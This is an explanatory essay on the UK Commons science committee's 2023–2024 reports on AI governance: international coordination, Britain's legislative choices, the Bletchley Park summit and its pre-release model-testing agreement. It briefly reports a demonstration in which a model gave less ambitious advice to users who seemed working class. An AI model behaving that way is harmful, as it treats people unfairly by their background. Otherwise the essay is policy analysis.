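# The international coordination challenge in the Commons committee's reports on AI governance, 2023–2024

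## Why did Greg Clark's committee say that AI rules must be international?

In August 2023 the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), listing twelve challenges that any system for governing artificial intelligence (AI) has to meet. The eleventh was the "International Coordination challenge". The committee wrote that AI is a global technology and that developing the frameworks to regulate it "must be an international undertaking". By the time it finished its inquiry in May 2024, the committee doubted that a single global regime was realistic or even desirable. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that Britain meant to push for common rules again.

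Almost nobody disputes that AI crosses borders. The implications for rule-makers are less clear, and the committee said rather little about them.

### The committee and its inquiry

A departmental select committee in the Commons is a cross-party group of up to eleven backbench MPs who examine one government department's spending, policies and administration. Its members choose a subject, gather written and spoken evidence and report to the House, as UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains. They cannot make law. The government is expected to reply, normally within 60 days, but the Institute for Government's *Select committees* notes that ministers often take longer. The reply to this committee's interim report came out on 16 November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 77 days after the report. The "must" in the eleventh challenge was therefore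 advice to one government about something that no government can do alone.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells, chaired the committee. He had been science minister in 2014–15 and business secretary from 2016 to 2019, according to Research Professional News' *Commons science committee chair Greg Clark departing as MP* (2024). He had previously chaired the committee until he rejoined the government in July 2022. He returned as chair unopposed that October, according to Wired-Gov's *Greg Clark MP elected Chair of Science and Technology Select Committee*.

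The inquiry opened on 20 October 2022 with nine questions, which Lewis Silkin's *House of Commons Select Committee seeks evidence on AI regulation* (2022) lists in full. Only one concerned other countries, and it was about what lessons Britain could learn from them. None raised the possibility of writing rules with them. By July 2023 the committee had received over 100 written submissions and questioned 24 witnesses, but in the four paragraphs that set out the eleventh challenge, international coordination (78 to 81), the members cited one witness and one written submission.

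In the meantime, the UK government had published its own plan, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It was a white paper, a formal statement of policy that may or may not lead to a law, and in it ministers proposed no immediate AI legislation. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. At first these principles would have no legal force. Ministers also promised to work for "interoperability" with other countries' rules, so that a firm could satisfy several sets of rules without starting afresh each time. In a statement carried by FE News' *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, they said this would ease the burden on business and let Britain embed its values as other countries' approaches developed.

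The committee named its twelve challenges: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, "black box" models whose results cannot be explained, open-source code, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination, and the possible threat to human existence. International coordination differs from the other eleven because it concerns who should respond to AI, rather than something AI does, needs or threatens. The members partly recognised this, since they asked the government to tackle all twelve through both domestic policy and "international engagement".

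### The argument, step by step

The committee never laid out its reasoning formally, but paragraphs 78–81, together with paragraph 119, contain an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. AI crosses national borders.
2. Different countries face similar problems from it.
3. They are dealing with those problems in different ways.
4. So they need a coordinated response.

AI crosses borders. The committee took this phrase from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and agreed with him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point in more detail: developers build systems in one jurisdiction, others deploy them elsewhere, and the harm may fall in a country that had no part in building them.

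Many products cross borders but are still regulated nationally. Manish Patel, who runs the healthcare firm Jiva.ai, gave an example on the first day of evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, as it was then called. He said that anyone selling an AI diagnostic tool must run clinical trials until the British or the American medical regulator approves it (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Two regulators can judge the same product separately. The maker spends more time and money, but patients in both countries are still protected.

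The fact that AI crosses borders is a reason for joint action when a country cannot protect itself by acting alone. A system that the country never allowed onto its market may still harm it. Or firms may respond to stricter rules by moving somewhere laxer, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives both as reasons for coordination. The committee's argument is weaker because its paragraphs on the subject include neither.

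The committee also did not explain why countries with similar problems must coordinate. Countries that share a problem have good reason to compare notes and copy what works, but they need to act together only if what one does changes the outcome for another. Most countries have similar road accidents, for example, yet some drive on the left and others on the right.

A shared problem also does not settle the right answer, even among people considering the same technology in the same country. At that first hearing, the machine-learning professor Maike Osborne suggested outlawing police use of facial recognition, then softened this to something "we should consider banning". Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, pointed out that the same technology might find an abducted child in a football crowd. Dawn Butler, a Labour member, said she was sceptical and scared of it.

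The committee's examples of different approaches were the British white paper, a draft European law that sorted AI uses by risk, and American calls for developers to behave responsibly. Whether such variety is a problem depends on how much harm it does and how much regulators can learn from it. Rebecca Long-Bailey, another Labour member, had asked Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade body, a similar question about whether she wanted international coordination or thought some competition between regulators was desirable. Holden called it "a balancing act of both". She thought that a distinctive British approach could attract firms, but that nobody would gain from a fragmented world market. The committee's discussion of coordination unfortunately omits her answer, which was the most direct evidence the members had on the point.

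*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared technical standards, later supported Holden's worry. It argues that divergent AI rules act like a trade barrier and hurt small firms most, to the advantage of large incumbents. This gives the committee a better reason to dislike divergence than simply that the rules differ.

### What Osborne said

The committee relied on Osborne to argue that similar problems call for a coordinated response. According to paragraph 79, Osborne had told the members that "internationally agreed and harmonised principles" were desirable "because the problems that we face are very similar". (The committee printed the name as Michael Osborne; *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*, from the professor's own college, Exeter College, Oxford, gives Maike.)

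Osborne's evidence was more cautious than the committee's account of it. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, had asked whether a universal regulatory system was possible, and whether different countries could have different systems. Osborne replied that it was certainly possible to have "some overriding principles", and that "in an ideal world" nations would harmonise them, but he did not quite answer the second question. The committee repeated his reason but left out the qualification "in an ideal world", and the words "internationally agreed" were its own.

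An earlier exchange suggests what the answer might have been. Osborne had told Clark that a single definition of AI was unlikely to emerge, so regulators would have to judge each application on its merits. Together, the two answers seem to point to a small set of common principles, with rules under them that vary by use and perhaps by country.

Harmonised principles are a modest demand. In October 2022 the White House had published five non-binding principles, including safety, protection from discrimination, and notice and explanation. These resemble the British white paper's principles of safety, fairness and transparency. Holden also told the committee that Britain and the European Union had "a very similar ethical underpinning" despite their different plans for regulation. If common principles were enough, the eleventh challenge was already well on the way to being solved in 2023. The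 committee clearly didn't think so and must have wanted something more, but it did not say what.

### Four things "coordination" could mean

Suppose a firm in one country builds a model that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers in two others, North and South. Both governments would readily sign a principle of fairness, but their rules differ. North requires an independent test for bias before any employer may use the model. South requires no test, but employers there must tell rejected applicants how the model scored them.

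The regulators might only talk. North might tell South that its testers found the model marking down applicants with career breaks, so that South can look for the same fault. The firm's legal duties don't change, but both countries learn from one country's tests. This is dialogue, and having similar problems is a good reason for it.

Interoperability goes further. North and South keep their different rules but agree on, say, a common format for test results and technical records, so the firm can prepare one file for both places. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that laws need not be identical as long as AI services and the means of showing compliance are portable between jurisdictions. The firm still has to pass the test in North and support the explanations in South, but it does much of the paperwork only once.

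Under harmonisation, North and South adopt the same rule. This saves the firm the most money, but the two countries lose the chance to find out whether tests or explanations do more for the applicants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reduced experimentation among the drawbacks of coordination, along with lost sovereignty and long negotiations.

A global regime would give a worldwide body control of the rules, and perhaps of the inspectors. It could also regulate firms in the country where they build their models. That matters a great deal for a model that could do damage in countries where no one has bought it, but little for a hiring tool, which any country can refuse to let in.

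*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' policies, grades alignment with international standards separately from international cooperation. The top mark for cooperation calls for joint research, shared information and coordinated policy-making, with no mention of identical laws.

The committee certainly wanted dialogue, since it hoped the government's planned AI summit would advance "a shared international understanding" of the technology. Interoperability is compatible with everything the members wrote, but they described it as one of the white paper's aims and did not use it in their own case for coordination. Osborne's evidence supports harmonisation, but of principles rather than rules.

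The eleventh challenge contains almost nothing about a global regime. In paragraph 123, the committee wrote that policymakers everywhere must address the twelve challenges, but that "different administrations may choose different ways to do this". The original claim also leaves room for variety, since the members wanted an international effort to develop "frameworks", in the plural.

The strongest reason for international coordination appears under the twelfth challenge, on threats to human life. There the committee reported Osborne's suggestion that the international control of nuclear weapons might serve as a template. It also quoted Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, who imagined a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone, including people on Earth, if anybody pressed it. Cohen said nobody would race if everybody understood what the button did. This argument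 applies even if countries don't have similar problems, because each is exposed to what the others do. Paragraphs 78–81 don't make that connection. The committee treated the subject as "related but separate", and so left this reason out of its case for coordination.

Some observers wanted developers to pause work on certain kinds of AI so that global rules could catch up. This was the most demanding kind of joint action then under discussion, and the committee was "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable" (paragraph 122). It gave no reasons, though it remarked that established firms sometimes use regulation to keep out newcomers. A worldwide pause would require the main AI powers to accept one rule and trust each other to keep it. Anyone who thinks that undeliverable ought to doubt a global regime too, so the 2024 report's scepticism was perhaps less of a reversal than it looks.

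None of this caused a split. The minutes for 19 July 2023 show that five Conservative and three Labour members were present and agreed all 124 paragraphs without a division (a formal vote). The Institute for Government notes that committee chairs usually aim for unanimity because a united report wins more support across parties. The broad phrase "an international undertaking" may have helped, since MPs who wanted a treaty and MPs who wanted a conference could both accept it.

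The committee used milder language in public. In its press release, available as Wired-Gov's *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, it asked for "greater international cooperation". Clark welcomed the summit but warned that if the government wanted to "go beyond talks", it might have to move faster on legislation at home.

His hurry makes sense given what an association of technology law teachers had told the committee. In the only written submission the committee cited on coordination, the association predicted that the European Union and the United States would set the world's AI standards de facto, without any treaty. If North is a big enough market, the firm with the hiring model may run North's bias test on every version it sells, and South would then get North's rule without having agreed to it.

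## Should Britain write its own AI rules or follow the United States and the European Union?

If the law teachers were right that American or European rules would reach British users anyway, Parliament might waste its time writing different ones. The committee instead concluded that Britain should pass its own law before the American and European rules became too established to change.

### Three approaches in the summer of 2023

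Britain planned to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A central government team would help existing regulators by tracking risks and looking for gaps. Ministers wrote in the white paper that they expected, "when parliamentary time allows", to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to its five principles. Such a duty would require regulators to take the principles into account but allow them to give other considerations more weight. But in July 2023 Sunak told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, that the first stages of his policy might need no legislation.

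The European Union was writing one law for every sector. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators were still arguing over the text when the committee reported. The draft would ban AI uses in its highest risk category, and the European Parliament wanted the ban to cover emotion recognition and predictive policing. The Act would also impose heavy duties on high-risk systems and transparency rules on tools such as ChatGPT.

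The United States had mostly issued advice. The White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022, set out five principles, one of which was that people should be able, where appropriate, to deal with a human instead of an automated system. In May 2023 officials met the leaders of Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI and urged them to adopt safeguards. The better-known voluntary commitments came on 21 July, two days after the MPs agreed their interim report, so they appear only in the committee's final report. Companies promised to test their models for weaknesses, share information about risks and help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's current best.

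Britain, the EU and the United States would each treat the hiring model from the earlier example differently. In Britain, regulators would apply the fairness principle to it alongside existing law. The EU's final text lists recruitment as high-risk, so the maker would need good data, activity logs, detailed documentation and human oversight. In the United States, the Blueprint would encourage employers to tell applicants about the model, but nobody could enforce that advice.

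The firms that gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee preferred the British plan. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called the EU's approach "a model of how not to do it". Katherine Holden of techUK objected that the EU's draft was very centralised and relied on a "static list" of high-risk uses that new inventions could make outdated. In June 2023, executives from 150 businesses published an open letter warning that the European Parliament's version would impose disproportionate costs and legal risks on companies developing foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), regardless of how the models were used.

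These critics had money at stake. Microsoft had just announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, techUK speaks for technology companies, and the executives were complaining about costs to businesses like theirs. They may still have been right. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, later complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, though he too had a national AI industry to protect. Holden's worry about the list was reasonable, and the Commission has since said it will update the list.

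The committee quoted nobody who defended the draft or spoke for the people it was meant to protect. It warned about firms that use regulation to keep out newcomers, but gave no similar warning about firms that ask for less regulation.

### The case for a British bill

The committee accepted most of the white paper. It called relying on existing regulators "a sensible starting point" because new ones take time to set up. It suspected that the twelve challenges would need stronger central coordination, and it asked ministers to find out which regulators lacked the powers or money to do the job. Its main complaint was that the approach already risked falling behind the technology.

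The parliamentary calendar made this urgent. A new session would open in November 2023 with the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned bills, and would be the last before a general election. The committee reckoned that if ministers did not bring in a bill then, Parliament was unlikely to pass an AI law before late 2025. By that time, it warned, the EU's Act "could become the de facto standard and be hard to displace". It therefore said ministers should introduce a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session. The only measure it named for the bill was the due-regard duty, which ministers had already said they expected to introduce.

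The committee was more hopeful in paragraph 124. It said Britain's AI expertise, lively industry and reputation for trustworthy regulation gave it a chance to become one of the "go-to places" for the technology. That chance was "time-limited", because other countries' frameworks might become the default even if they were worse. Greg Clark made the same case in PoliticsHome's *Government Urged To "Get On With" Regulating AI*. He feared that European or American rules would become "the default means of regulation" even if Britain had thought of something better, and hoped that other countries might copy a British model.

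Clark's two remarks describe different ways for a rule to spread. Firms may follow a large market's rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two, or governments may copy a law they admire. Britain is too small a market to count on the first, so its hopes rested on other governments copying its law. Legislating early makes that more likely, but only if other governments can see that the law works.

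The proposed bill was poorly suited to this contest. Its duty of due regard would have bound regulators but placed no direct obligation on firms. The EU's final Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and applies to firms anywhere that put a system on the EU market. A company facing both would surely design its product around the EU's rules.

A better argument for the bill was domestic. Clark told PoliticsHome that without one, AI would keep spreading for two years while Britain lacked "the statutory means to govern it". That would be a reason to legislate even if every other country ignored the bill.

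The usual precedent for the committee's fear is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. It also covers firms outside Europe, some of which found it simplest to extend parts of it to all their customers. Britain, by contrast, adopted the GDPR as a member state and kept a version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Its experience suggests that a rule is hard to displace once regulators and firms have organised themselves around it, but is little evidence of the European market's influence.

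### Leading, aligning or bridging

Four researchers at Cambridge and a colleague in Valencia told the committee that Britain could instead bring countries together and "act as a bridge between different systems", while nudging the global discussion towards its own approach. The committee reported this in paragraph 118, and six paragraphs later it urged ministers to act quickly before other jurisdictions got ahead. It did not consider whether Britain could bring countries together while also competing with them.

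Suppose Britain joins North and South as a third market for the hiring model. To lead, it would need a rule that neither has, such as a yearly check on whom employers actually hired, and evidence that the rule works better than theirs. To align, it would copy North's bias test. The firm would then have one fewer set of rules to learn, but nobody would have much reason to look to Britain for ideas. To act as a bridge, Britain would write few rules of its own. It would accept North's test results and South's records of explanations as evidence of good practice, and try to persuade each country to accept the other's. North and South might well distrust a go-between that was openly trying to replace their rules with its own.

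Britain could follow the European Union on products such as hiring tools, where European legislators were far ahead, and try to lead on testing the most powerful models, where every government was just starting in 2023. That seems more practical than choosing to lead or follow on everything. But it would need a different bill from the one the committee requested, which put a single duty on all regulators and did not specifically address powerful models.

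### Donelan's case for waiting

The King's Speech did not include an AI bill. In their formal reply to the committee that November, ministers said they would not introduce AI-specific legislation immediately, according to the law firm Bristows. On 13 December 2023 Clark asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether to expect a bill during the session, and she replied "No".

According to the committee's transcript, she argued that no country yet had "a full handle on exactly what the risks are", so a law written then might aim at the wrong things and stifle innovation. New models would also arrive within six months, whereas a bill takes about a year to pass. Britain had already set up an institute that could evaluate models, while officials in Brussels had told her that their equivalent would not be fully working for two to three years. She added that some EU member states had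 "deep concerns" about their own Act.

Clark asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan answered that the principles were only a starting point. When he asked again what the problem would be, she said that this was only one aspect of what people might want in a law. Clark pointed out that it was the aspect the government itself had said would need legislation. Donelan agreed that the government would "eventually" have to legislate, but said "it would be very peculiar" to do so on that aspect alone. She added that every country would have to legislate at some stage.

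Clark made the stronger argument. Uncertainty about the risks is a good reason not to fix detailed technical requirements in law, but the due-regard duty contained no such requirements. Ministers had already chosen the principles and wanted regulators to follow them. If a bill takes a year to pass, waiting to introduce it also delays the law further.

Donelan had a stronger argument when she compared a bill with testing. An institute that could examine the next models before their release would do more about their risks than a legal duty that took effect afterwards, provided the companies gave it access. They had no legal obligation to do so, and by May 2024 the committee was worried by reports that the institute had struggled to get access to unreleased models.

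### A right to be different

In its final report the committee still defended a British approach, but with less urgency. It described the EU's Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as "clear attempts to secure competitive regulatory advantage". It conceded that the size of the EU and US markets might make their rules the de facto standard, which it called the "Brussels effect" and the "Washington effect". But it said Britain was "entitled" to an approach that did not "unthinkingly replicate" anyone else's, and that the next government should borrow whatever worked.

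The doubt was whether British rules would do any good if firms designed their products for larger markets, not whether Britain was entitled to make them. Paragraphs 129 to 133 contain little on this question beyond references to the distinctiveness of the British approach and the success of the government's AI summit.

The committee thought the EU's law too prescriptive and likely to work unevenly across member states. It criticised the American order for imposing requirements only on federal bodies and otherwise relying on companies' promises. This criticism contradicts paragraph 100 of the same report, where the committee explained that the order also placed testing and reporting requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. The American approach was therefore stricter on powerful models than the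 committee's criticism implied, and stricter than anything in Britain.

The committee also softened its demand for a bill. In 2023 it wanted one in the next parliamentary session, but in 2024 it wrote that the next government should "be ready" to legislate if regulators' existing powers and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

### What happened to the British bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and promised to go further than the committee had asked. Its reply to the final report, which UK Parliament dates to 10 January 2025, accepted that Britain needed AI-specific legislation. The government promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Existing regulators would handle most other uses. Whittaker,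 in *Governance of AI*, a law-firm summary of the reply, added that ministers would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and that the consultation was expected in spring 2025. Five days after the reply, technology minister Feryal Clark repeated the manifesto promise of binding requirements on "the handful of companies" leading the field in a written answer to an MP (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

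Clark's committee had feared that missing the 2023 session would delay a law until late 2025, but by December 2026 there was still no UK AI Act. That November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) said the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, still depended on companies' cooperation.

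Pressure for legislation had since grown. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill. Its proposals, summarised in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), look much like the EU's approach. The bill would sort systems by risk, ban some uses, require advance approval for others and create a single AI regulator. Clark's committee had been content to start with the existing regulators, but the Joint Committee found that inadequate. In its fuller report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinated it.

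The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, was also promoting a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers supported it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Ministers were reluctant to say what they would do instead. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to MPs that September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government seeking global leadership while struggling to agree how far rules should go. On 20 November the government answered the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave no timetable for a bill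 but indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

Burnham reversed the committee's order by seeking international agreement first, through a proposed Manchester Compact. Clark had wanted a domestic law first, partly so that Britain would have a model to show the world. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and no unique approach that everyone must adopt. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that at the United Nations in September he had offered Britain as an "honest broker". He had in effect chosen the role of bridge that the Cambridge researchers described. That role suits a country with few AI rules of its own, though it also gives ministers a convenient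 reason not to write more.

### Did European rules become the default?

The American half of the prediction failed first. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. Three days later he told officials to undo measures taken under it that hindered American dominance in AI. States had been legislating where Congress had not, and the committee had counted their many bills as part of the American approach, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At the United Nations in September 2026, hours before Burnham spoke, Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". There may still be a Washington effect, but it now encourages other governments to regulate less.

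The EU went ahead with its AI Act, but more slowly than it first planned. The Act became law on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, about a month later than the committee had expected, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August, about two months later than expected. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving makers of high-risk systems more time, until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. The proposed delay to some of its main duties makes the Act a weak candidate for a world standard, at least for those duties.

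The EU's rules for general-purpose models are more likely to spread beyond Europe than its rules for products such as hiring tools. A developer that trains one model for the whole world can't easily do the safety testing for European customers alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in 2025, although Meta refused. British users of those companies' models probably get some benefit from the EU's rules without any action by Parliament. The maker of a hiring tool can more easily sell a separate European version, keeping the required logs and documents for that version only.

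European rules have not become the default in the way Clark feared. They bind British firms that sell in the EU, and they have influenced what some British parliamentarians want. But a firm that sells a hiring tool only to employers in Britain must still follow British equality, consumer and data protection law, most of which predates ChatGPT.

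## What did the committee want from the UK's AI summit, and what did it get?

In the autumn of 2023, a global summit on AI safety offered Britain a quicker way than legislation to influence other countries. Sunak had announced in June that Britain would host it, and the committee's interim report advised on how to run it. Ministers did much of what the committee wanted on the guest list but rather less on the agenda. The summit's most concrete result was a promise by AI companies to let governments test new models before release, which the committee had not requested.

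### What the committee asked for

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made three requests in paragraphs 119 and 120. It wanted the summit's discussions to be based on its twelve challenges. It wanted the UK to invite "as wide a range of countries as possible" to develop a shared understanding of AI's problems and opportunities. It also wanted a separate forum where "like-minded countries who share liberal, democratic values" could improve their protection against enemies of those values, "state and otherwise".

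The committee did not name the enemies, though two witnesses had mentioned China as a rival. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK said the West had to stay ahead with values that were "effectively pro-democracy". Adrian Joseph of BT feared that Britain would lose out to the large technology companies "and possibly China". David Davis, a fellow Conservative, told Clark in the Commons on 29 June that the exercise would be futile without China. Clark agreed that it should be global, but expected like-minded nations to handle security together.

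Sunak had described a narrower summit. On 4 July the Liaison Committee asked him whether it might lead to an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. China and Russia both belong to the IAEA. Sunak answered that such bodies were "long into the distance", and that talking "with like-minded countries" was a sensible first step. The Financial Times later noted that the government had initially described the whole summit as a meeting of like-minded countries. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted a separate meeting for those countries alongside a much larger one.

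Sunak was probably right about the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors work under binding agreements and know what they are looking for. In 2023 governments had no such agreement on AI, and scientists were still working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The committee did not ask for an inspectorate either.

### The invitation to China

The committee agreed its report on 19 July, before the government confirmed it would invite China. Ministers were still debating the invitation when the report came out on 31 August, according to Bloomberg News' *UK MPs Propose Allies Form AI Union to Guard Against Adversaries* (2023). At the launch, Clark said Sunak should invite China "to have as many voices there as possible", but that some security matters needed "a more trusted forum". He told PoliticsHome that Britain had to discuss its national security with allies "in a private closed space".

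Bloomberg News pointed out that Britain already had forums for such talks. Britain shared intelligence with the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand through Five Eyes and belonged to NATO. The committee did not explain what a new forum would add. One possible answer is that neither group includes Japan or South Korea, and neither was set up to negotiate with AI companies.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation in September, noting that it was one of the leading nations in the technology, James and Young reported for Reuters. Donelan defended the decision on similar grounds after the summit. She told MPs that there could be no "substantive conversation about AI" without the leading AI nations, and that China was second in the world (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

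The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, China and the United States, backed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. Clark told the Commons that getting the Americans, Europeans and Chinese to agree a communiqué was "a considerable achievement".

The 28 countries at the summit contain most of the world's people but make up only about one in seven of the United Nations' members, so the meeting was broad but could have been broader. The government best met the committee's request by including China, which was politically the hardest part of it.

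### Two meetings on the second day

Six days after the summit closed, the committee questioned two of the people behind it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had been Sunak's representative for the summit. Emran Mian was the senior official for digital technologies at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

According to the committee's transcript, Clifford said that every country took part in the first day but that the second had two tracks. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed to produce a scientific report. Sunak chaired the other for like-minded countries only: the G7 group of large, rich democracies, plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Those countries reached the testing agreement with the companies.

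Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, had seen confused reports that China had refused to join the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had decided early on not to include China in that conversation. He gave two reasons:

- Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China, and western ones had none inside it, so the two sets of companies were "in two separate universes".
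- The tests were "quite intrusive", and the countries running them needed aligned values and a long history of security cooperation.

He added that China already controlled its AI companies more strictly than western countries controlled theirs, partly because a state without free speech has to tightly restrict its models.

The second reason is better than the first. Testing whether a model can help plan a biological attack may produce instructions for one, which no government would want to share with a rival. The first reason depended on the state of the market in 2023, which Bell warned could change. It changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone in the world could download. Even a Chinese model with no British customers could help someone attack Britain.

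The committee therefore got its closed meeting, but not much of a forum. The meeting was one track on one day, and it dealt with companies' models rather than a common defence against hostile states. The guests also didn't all fit the committee's description. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so security ties and a useful AI industry probably counted for at least as much as liberal democracy in deciding whom to invite.

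### The other eleven challenges

The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, four days after the interim report came out. They had little in common with the committee's list. Three were about the safety of frontier AI, one about safety research, and the last about showing how safe AI could do good.

As the summit closed, Clark congratulated the government in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), but said that existential risk was "just one of the 12 governance challenges" and that many "here and now" problems also needed an urgent response. His examples were AI that makes bias worse, fakes people's words or reveals personal data, and the unsettled question of whether developers should have to make their models open source.

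At the hearing on 8 November he asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk. Clifford said it did, and that delegates had discussed it. At one session the government's new AI Safety Institute had demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian said that people had "massively oversold" the supposed split between those worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones.

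The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) largely supports them. Delegates talked about discrimination, faked election material, open-source models, skills, market concentration, and access to data and computing power. But the summary does not mention copyright or liability, which were also among the committee's challenges. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, told Donelan that the creative industries were "bitterly disappointed" to be left out. She replied that a two-day meeting could not include everybody, and that ministers had met separately with the creative industries beforehand.

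Participants at the Bletchley summit discussed bias but reached no agreement on it. The companies' promise covered only the most extreme risks, and the scientific report was to be about frontier AI, so the summit did nothing about problems such as a biased hiring tool.

Still, there were good reasons for a narrow agenda. Clifford said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and that he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. Mian argued that existing regulators could deal with most harms from the use of AI, and that "the gap" was in safety. Britain can keep out a biased hiring tool by itself, but it can't keep out the effects of a dangerous model built abroad, so the government's agenda suited an international meeting better than the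 committee's twelve challenges did.

That argument only works if somebody at home is dealing with the rest, and Clark had reason to doubt that anyone was. He asked Mian whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound) from disrupting an election, and Mian did not know. Clark also raised the government's voluntary standard for public bodies to record how they use algorithms, which by his count had produced only six reports in over a year. Clifford suggested that regulators might need more skills and staff rather than new powers. Clark accepted this might be so, but thought it "worth checking".

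The government replied to the interim report two weeks after the summit. It agreed with the twelve challenges and listed the summit, the declaration and the new institute among the steps it had already taken on them, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, a law-firm summary. Bristows, another law firm, reported that ministers also promised to keep working through the G7, the United Nations and international standards bodies, and to attend the next two summits, but remarked that much of the reply repeated earlier announcements. Neither firm mentioned any plan for a permanent security forum.

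### What the countries and companies agreed

Clifford told the committee that the summit had four main results besides putting AI safety on the international agenda.

The first was the declaration, in which governments agreed on a description of frontier AI and its risks and agreed to work together on them. Donelan listed some of its principles for MPs, including human rights, transparency, fairness, privacy and human oversight. Clifford admitted that the organisers had to keep it "relatively high-level". When Dawn Butler asked whether it was binding, he said it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticised the lack of clear steps towards regulation.

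The second was a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI could do and how dangerous it might be, without policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead it. Each of the 28 countries would nominate an expert, preferably an academic without large commercial interests. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Bell worried that the report would be out of date by the time 28 people had agreed on it, and Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would be only six months away.

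This was the closest the summit came to the "shared international understanding" the committee wanted. It also lasted, as Bengio's report grew into the *International AI Safety Report*, which had a new edition in 2026.

The third result was the testing agreement, which nine companies joined: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Before releasing their next models, the companies would work with governments to test them for the most extreme risks, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

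Clifford said private companies' own tests were not enough because they do not know enough about the worst national security threats to test for them properly. He added that OpenAI had little competition when it spent six months testing GPT-4, mostly by itself, and that a company with several rivals close behind would lose more with each extra month of testing.

The government's testers would use a model in the form the public would use, so they would question a chatbot if that was what the company planned to offer. They would ask for the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), only if the company planned to let anybody download and alter it. Clifford said the companies had also agreed not to train future versions on the testers' questions.

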